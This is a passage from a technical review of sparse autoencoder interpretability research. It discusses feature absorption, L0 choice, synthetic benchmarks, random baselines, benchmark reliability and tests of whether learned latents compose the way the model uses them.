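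The measured gains are still real, since a parent's latent that fires on all the right inputs is better than one with exceptions. But the first-letter measure detects latents that fail to fire when they should, so it would miss a parent's column that contains some of its children. The problem should be milder when the parent usually occurs without any particular child, as "starts with S" usually occurs without "short".

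### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE with the wrong L0 can mix correlated features even when they have no hierarchy. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with five features, each present in 40 percent of inputs, so that two are active on average. Feature 0 tends to occur with each of the others. An SAE with L0 set to 2 recovered all five features. Another SAE started at the correct solution but with L0 set to 1.8, and it moved away from that solution during training. Its latents for the other four features each gained a component of feature 0. When feature 0 was negatively correlated with the others, this component was negative.

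This SAE started at the correct solution, so it mixed features because doing so lowered the loss, not because it got stuck during training. In a larger toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at L0 = 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the true features, held to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Choosing between the two by reconstruction error would therefore have meant rejecting the correct features. Setting L0 too high also mixed features, though many latents stayed correct.

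Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most public SAEs have too low an L0. In their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, latents were most useful for classifying text at an L0 of around 200, while public SAEs very commonly have an L0 below 100. However, no single L0 is likely to suit every latent. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, first-letter latents were cleanest at an L0 between about 25 and 100, depending on the layer, and the best L0 also varied by letter.

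### Whether wider SAEs find the basic parts

Since Anthropic's first report of splitting in 2023, researchers have disagreed about what happens as SAEs get wider. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that no width gives a list of features that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They inserted latents from wider SAEs for GPT-2 small into narrower ones. Some improved the reconstruction, which showed that the narrower SAE had been missing information. Others made it worse because they repeated information the narrower SAE already captured, and some of these each resembled several of its latents.

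Leask and colleagues looked for parts inside latents by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder columns of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE represented each column using about four of its 2,304 latents. The column for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The capital-E part would be expected from absorption, which can put a spelling feature inside the latent for a particular name.

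The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the columns, leaving 45 percent unexplained. It is also trained to be sparse, and the parts it finds may themselves be blends. The decomposition is therefore good evidence that many latents are not basic units, but weaker evidence that the parts it finds are basic units.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that each of a model's vectors is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and that any 2K of the feature directions are linearly independent, by some margin. They prove that if the combinations are varied enough, no other list satisfying the same independence condition can describe the vectors exactly with fewer active features per input. A shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many. They also prove that an SAE too narrow for the whole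 list still recovers the most common features, given the right sparsity and a loss close enough to the best possible. This result also requires each feature to sometimes occur without each of the others.

A further theorem covers parents and children, which break that last condition. It guarantees, for common enough families in a wide enough SAE, latents that fire when the parent is present and latents that fire when each child is. This seems to contradict the absorption toy model, but the two differ in what they assume about sizes. Let p and c be the parent's and child's directions, and x and y their sizes. Then

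xp + yc = (x − y)p + y(c + p)

The right-hand side is absorption. In the toy model, x and y are both 1, so x − y is 0 and the parent's latent does not activate. Peng and colleagues allow the child's value y to exceed the parent's value x, so x − y can be negative. Latents cannot be negative, so the absorbed version no longer reconstructs every input.

They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 percent of the directions for one model and 69.4 percent for the other had a match in every wider SAE, with a match defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is loose for studying composed features. A direction halfway between two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so a blend in one SAE could count as a match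 for one of its ingredients in another. The result also doesn't conflict with what Leask and colleagues found, since a wider SAE can keep most of the old directions and add combinations of them.

The results for parents bear more directly on absorption. Peng and colleagues followed the latent for texts that begin with "a" and measured how often it fired for three of the two-letter beginnings it should cover:

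| SAE width | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, the latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each taken on part of the direction for "a". The parent feature "a" reappeared at the largest width. The SAEs also differed in how many latents they could use per input, with a limit of 32 for the narrow ones and 128 for the widest. When Peng and colleagues let the narrower SAEs use as many latents as the widest, the parent was no longer lost at the middle width. They concluded that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting, which agrees with *Sparse but Wrong*.

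It is not yet known whether parents also return in SAEs trained on the internal activations of language models, where Chanin and colleagues found that absorption increased with width. Peng and colleagues describe testing this as a natural next step. Their theorems also do not cover the 2024 toy model. Each of its inputs has two active features, so the theorems would require any four feature directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible in a plane.

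## How to test whether an SAE has found the right features

A latent can blend two features because of the data, the loss function or a training run that got stuck, and each cause needs a different fix. In a toy model, an experimenter can find out which cause is responsible. For language models, researchers have to rely on benchmark scores and on experiments that change the model's activations.

### Auditing a toy model

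The first step is to plot the activations that the SAE will receive, since they are all it can learn from. Shehper pointed out that two different sets of features could have produced the 2024 data with equal sizes, and a plot would have shown this. If the activations have too many dimensions to plot, the experimenter can plot them in the plane of two true features at a time. For the parent and child in the absorption experiment, this plot would have one point for the parent alone, one for both features, one for neither, and none for the child alone. If a different set of features would give the same plot, the experimenter should change the data before judging any SAE, for example by varying the sizes or letting each feature occur alone.

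The next step is to find the loss of the intended solution by training another SAE on the same data and with the same λ, keeping its decoder columns fixed at the true directions and training only the encoder and biases. Using the true feature amounts as activations would give a misleading loss, because the penalty makes the best activations smaller than the true amounts, and a one-layer encoder may be unable to compute them.

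If an SAE with composed features has a lower loss than one with the true features, composed features are better under the training objective, and longer training won't help. If it has a higher loss, training failed to find a better solution, as probably happened with the 2024 SAEs that missed the true features on mostly single-feature inputs. The true features still might not be the best solution in that case, because there could be a composed solution with an even lower loss that didn't turn up in any training run.

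Training an SAE normally from the true features, as in *Sparse but Wrong*, gives some evidence about whether the loss favors those features. If the SAE stays where it started, it is at least in a local minimum. Toy experiments should report the loss with the true directions fixed, after ordinary training, and after training from the true features.

### Thousands of known features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) scaled up the toy model to 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is a random direction, and about 34 are active at a time. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a child occurs only with its parent and never with a sibling. A child's size also rises and falls with its parent's. The most common features occur in up to 40 percent of inputs and the rarest in about 0.05 percent. Weak random correlations make some features more likely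 to occur together.

The benchmark has two scores for recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the decoder directions match the true features. It is the average cosine similarity when each latent is paired with a different true feature, using the pairing that makes this average highest. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to its decoder column, and measures whether the latent fires on the right inputs.

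Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Supervised linear probes reached 0.974 on the most common features, so a linear detector could have done better.

Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed their inputs best but recovered the true features poorly. Their encoder picks the latent whose column best fits the vector, subtracts that part, and repeats this on the remainder. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so their directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but both recovery scores fell. With more overlap, a step-by-step search has more ways to rebuild a vector from the wrong features.

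The SAE's width also affects the results. With a quarter as many latents as features, an SAE can lower its reconstruction error by mixing features, so perfect recovery would conflict with its training objective. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width to match the situation in language models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on what looks like an easier task. The 3,200 features occurred independently, and the SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which matched the average number of features active per input. Even so, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. TopK SAEs, which keep exactly 20 latents active on every input, recovered 43 percent.

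The SAEs could explain most of the variance while missing most of the true features, partly because some features occurred far more often than others. Korznikov and colleagues spread the features' probabilities evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 6 percent down to 3 in a million. With this distribution, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 percent for almost 99 percent. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features.

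Differences in feature frequency don't explain every failure. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 percent of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 and explained about 67 percent of the variance. The data have 3,200 feature directions in only 100 dimensions, so the other active features add a random error to each feature's readout. This error is about 0.45 times the feature's typical size, compared with about 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. TopK's success shows that an SAE can still learn the true features. Comparing losses with the true directions fixed would show whether the other three kinds of SAE failed because of a misleading objective or poor training.

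Rankings can also reverse between setups. When Korznikov and colleagues trained their four kinds of SAE on SynthSAEBench, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best, but they used different training settings and a different recovery score, and did not test TopK. A single synthetic dataset is therefore a poor basis for choosing an SAE. A better test varies the feature frequencies and the amount of overlap, and reports recovery separately for common and rare features. It also lists the second-closest true feature for each latent, because a latent that blends two features can look like a fair match for either one.

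### Random baselines on language models

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual scores for language-model SAEs distinguish a trained SAE from one that has learned little. They built three baselines. One froze the decoder columns at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder in the same way. The third, called the "soft-frozen" decoder, let the decoder columns move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

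The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best single latent to recognise a property of a text, such as its language or topic. The editing score measures whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
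|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each score. The soft-frozen decoder does best on editing, and training can move its columns well away from their random starting directions. A column with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that direction. Raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.68, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the looser limit.

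The frozen decoder does best on probing, but probing depends only on when the latents fire, which the encoder determines, and this baseline's encoder was still trained. The frozen encoder is the fairer comparison for that score, and it trails by 0.08. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new kind of SAE and looking at the gap on each score separately rather than giving an overall pass or fail.

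### Checking the scores against known features

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested whether SAEs that recover the true features better also get better benchmark scores. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and evaluated them on synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests.

Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few latents, tracked MCC best, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87 depending on the task and the number of latents. Targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether deleting latents harms only the intended classifier, had almost no correlation with MCC at its usual setting (−0.03). Spurious correlation removal, which deletes latents to remove a misleading cue from a classifier, had a correlation of 0.65 when it deleted ten latents and −0.64 when it deleted 500. Even with ten, it scored 11 of the 35 SAEs above a perfect one that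 used the true features. On a language model, the scores from both deletion methods sometimes fell as training went on. Chanin advises against using either method.

Another of Chanin's controls bears directly on composed features. It shuffled the decoder columns of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that every latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction:

| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder |
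|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 |

The score for automatic descriptions measures how well a language model can predict when a latent fires, given a written description of that latent. Neither this score nor sparse probing takes the decoder into account, so a latent that fires correctly on dogs scores just as well on both even if its decoder column also contains "animal".

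Probing with many latents can hide composed features, because a classifier can add "red circle" and "red square" to get "red". With 16 latents, probe accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check the editing and description scores against known features, because both need real text.

A sensible minimum for detecting composed features is to probe with one latent and with several, and to add a test that depends on the decoder. Chanin found that sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 tasks, was the most reliable score. It also matters to repeat the training with different seeds, because when four similar SAEs were compared using three seeds, the best SAE on several scores was different for each seed.

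### Combining features

If separate latents stand for "yellow" and "shovel", they should all fire on "yellow shovel". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, first tested this on toy data with 10, 50 or 100 independent features in 50 dimensions. They compared the set of latents that fired when two features were both present with the set that fired for either feature alone. The overlap was typically between 0.8 and 1, where 1 means the sets are identical. It was lowest for narrow SAEs on the data with 10 features, mostly because some of the expected latents did not fire.

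An average in that range can hide a composed latent. In the four-feature data of *Broken Latents*, whenever features 0 and 1 were both present, one latent fired in place of their separate latents. The overlap for that pair would be 0, but if the other five pairs were perfect, the average would still be 0.83. The test inputs also had only one or two active features. In the data with 100 features, about 20 were active at a time, so such inputs would almost never have appeared during training.

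Results were much worse on language models. When Bolik and colleagues added between one and five adjectives to a noun, typically 20 to 60 percent of the latents that had fired on the noun stopped firing. Absorption could cause this, but the pattern was similar in Matryoshka SAEs, which are supposed to reduce absorption. The model itself may also represent a noun differently after an adjective, so the SAE may not be the cause. The test is therefore more useful for finding suspicious pairs than for grading a whole SAE. TopK SAEs can't pass it, since they must drop one latent to add another.

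### Which features the model uses

Even a perfect description of the activations may not match the features that the model uses. In 2025, Chughtai and Bushnaq argued that the activations at a single layer can't show which features those are. Suppose every input is red or blue, and a square or a circle. An SAE with four latents could use one for each combination, so that one is active per input, or two for colour and two for shape, so that two are active. A sparsity objective therefore favours the combinations, even if the later layers treat colour and shape separately.

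This preference depends on how many features are active at once. If k colours and k shapes are active, there are k² combinations and 2k separate features. Combinations are sparser when k is 1, the two are equally sparse when k is 2, and separate features are sparser when k is 3 or more. In the discussion that followed, one of the authors gave this as a case where a well-tuned SAE would learn the separate features. But the model may not use the sparser description.

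A commenter objected that the product structure can be detected without looking at later layers. For example, "red square" minus "red circle" equals "blue square" minus "blue circle", because both equal "square" minus "circle". Four unrelated features would not normally have this property. The reply was that one could notice the structure, but that its presence in the activations doesn't mean the model uses it. A later neuron might respond to anything red or only to red squares, and the earlier activations could be identical in both cases.

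Another commenter thought the distinction mattered little, because the effects of "red square" and "red circle" together cover those of "red". The reply was that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which also contain all the information in some form, and that an SAE is meant to find the model's own way of dividing it up. This is persuasive if the goal is to understand how a model computes something, but a researcher who only wants to detect red squares could use either set of latents.

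Changing the activations and measuring the model's response can give more direct evidence. Let g be the model's score for some answer. An experimenter can edit the colour and the shape separately and compute

g(red square) − g(red circle) − g(blue square) + g(blue circle)

The result is zero if the later layers read colour and shape separately and add their effects, but generally nonzero if they respond to the combination of red and square.

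Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured interactions between SAE latents. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed random subsets of their contributions, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They then calculated the share of this variation that the sum of the latents' individual effects left unexplained. For subject-verb agreement in the language model Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was about 2 percent. It rose to about 12 percent when they replaced the 16 contributions with random rotations that had the same sum and spanned the same space. The SAE latents left less variation unexplained than the rotations in all 18 combinations of model and task.

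This is good evidence that the latents are not arbitrary axes, since the later layers respond to them more simply than to random mixtures. But a random rotation is a weak baseline, because latents for "red" and latents for "red square" could both outperform it. The study did not compare SAE latents with a set of separated features. The test also can't measure the effects of colour and shape separately within a composed latent, because removing "red square" removes both. And if the later computation were linear, individual effects would add up perfectly for any choice of directions.

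The latents did interact to some extent. Allowing for interactions between pairs improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 combinations, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. The interactions were much stronger when Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 8B by adding up to 16 published SAE directions to its activations. Individual effects predicted the ranking of the resulting question-answering benchmark scores with a correlation of only 0.59, and allowing for pairs raised it to 0.78. Testing latents one at a time is therefore not enough if they will be combined.

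The most informative experiment for a suspected composed latent is to split its column into the proposed parts, then remove each part alone and both together. Chanin and colleagues did a simple version when they removed the S direction from the "short" latent's column. Measuring several behaviours is useful because a model may use "red" for one task and "red square" for another.
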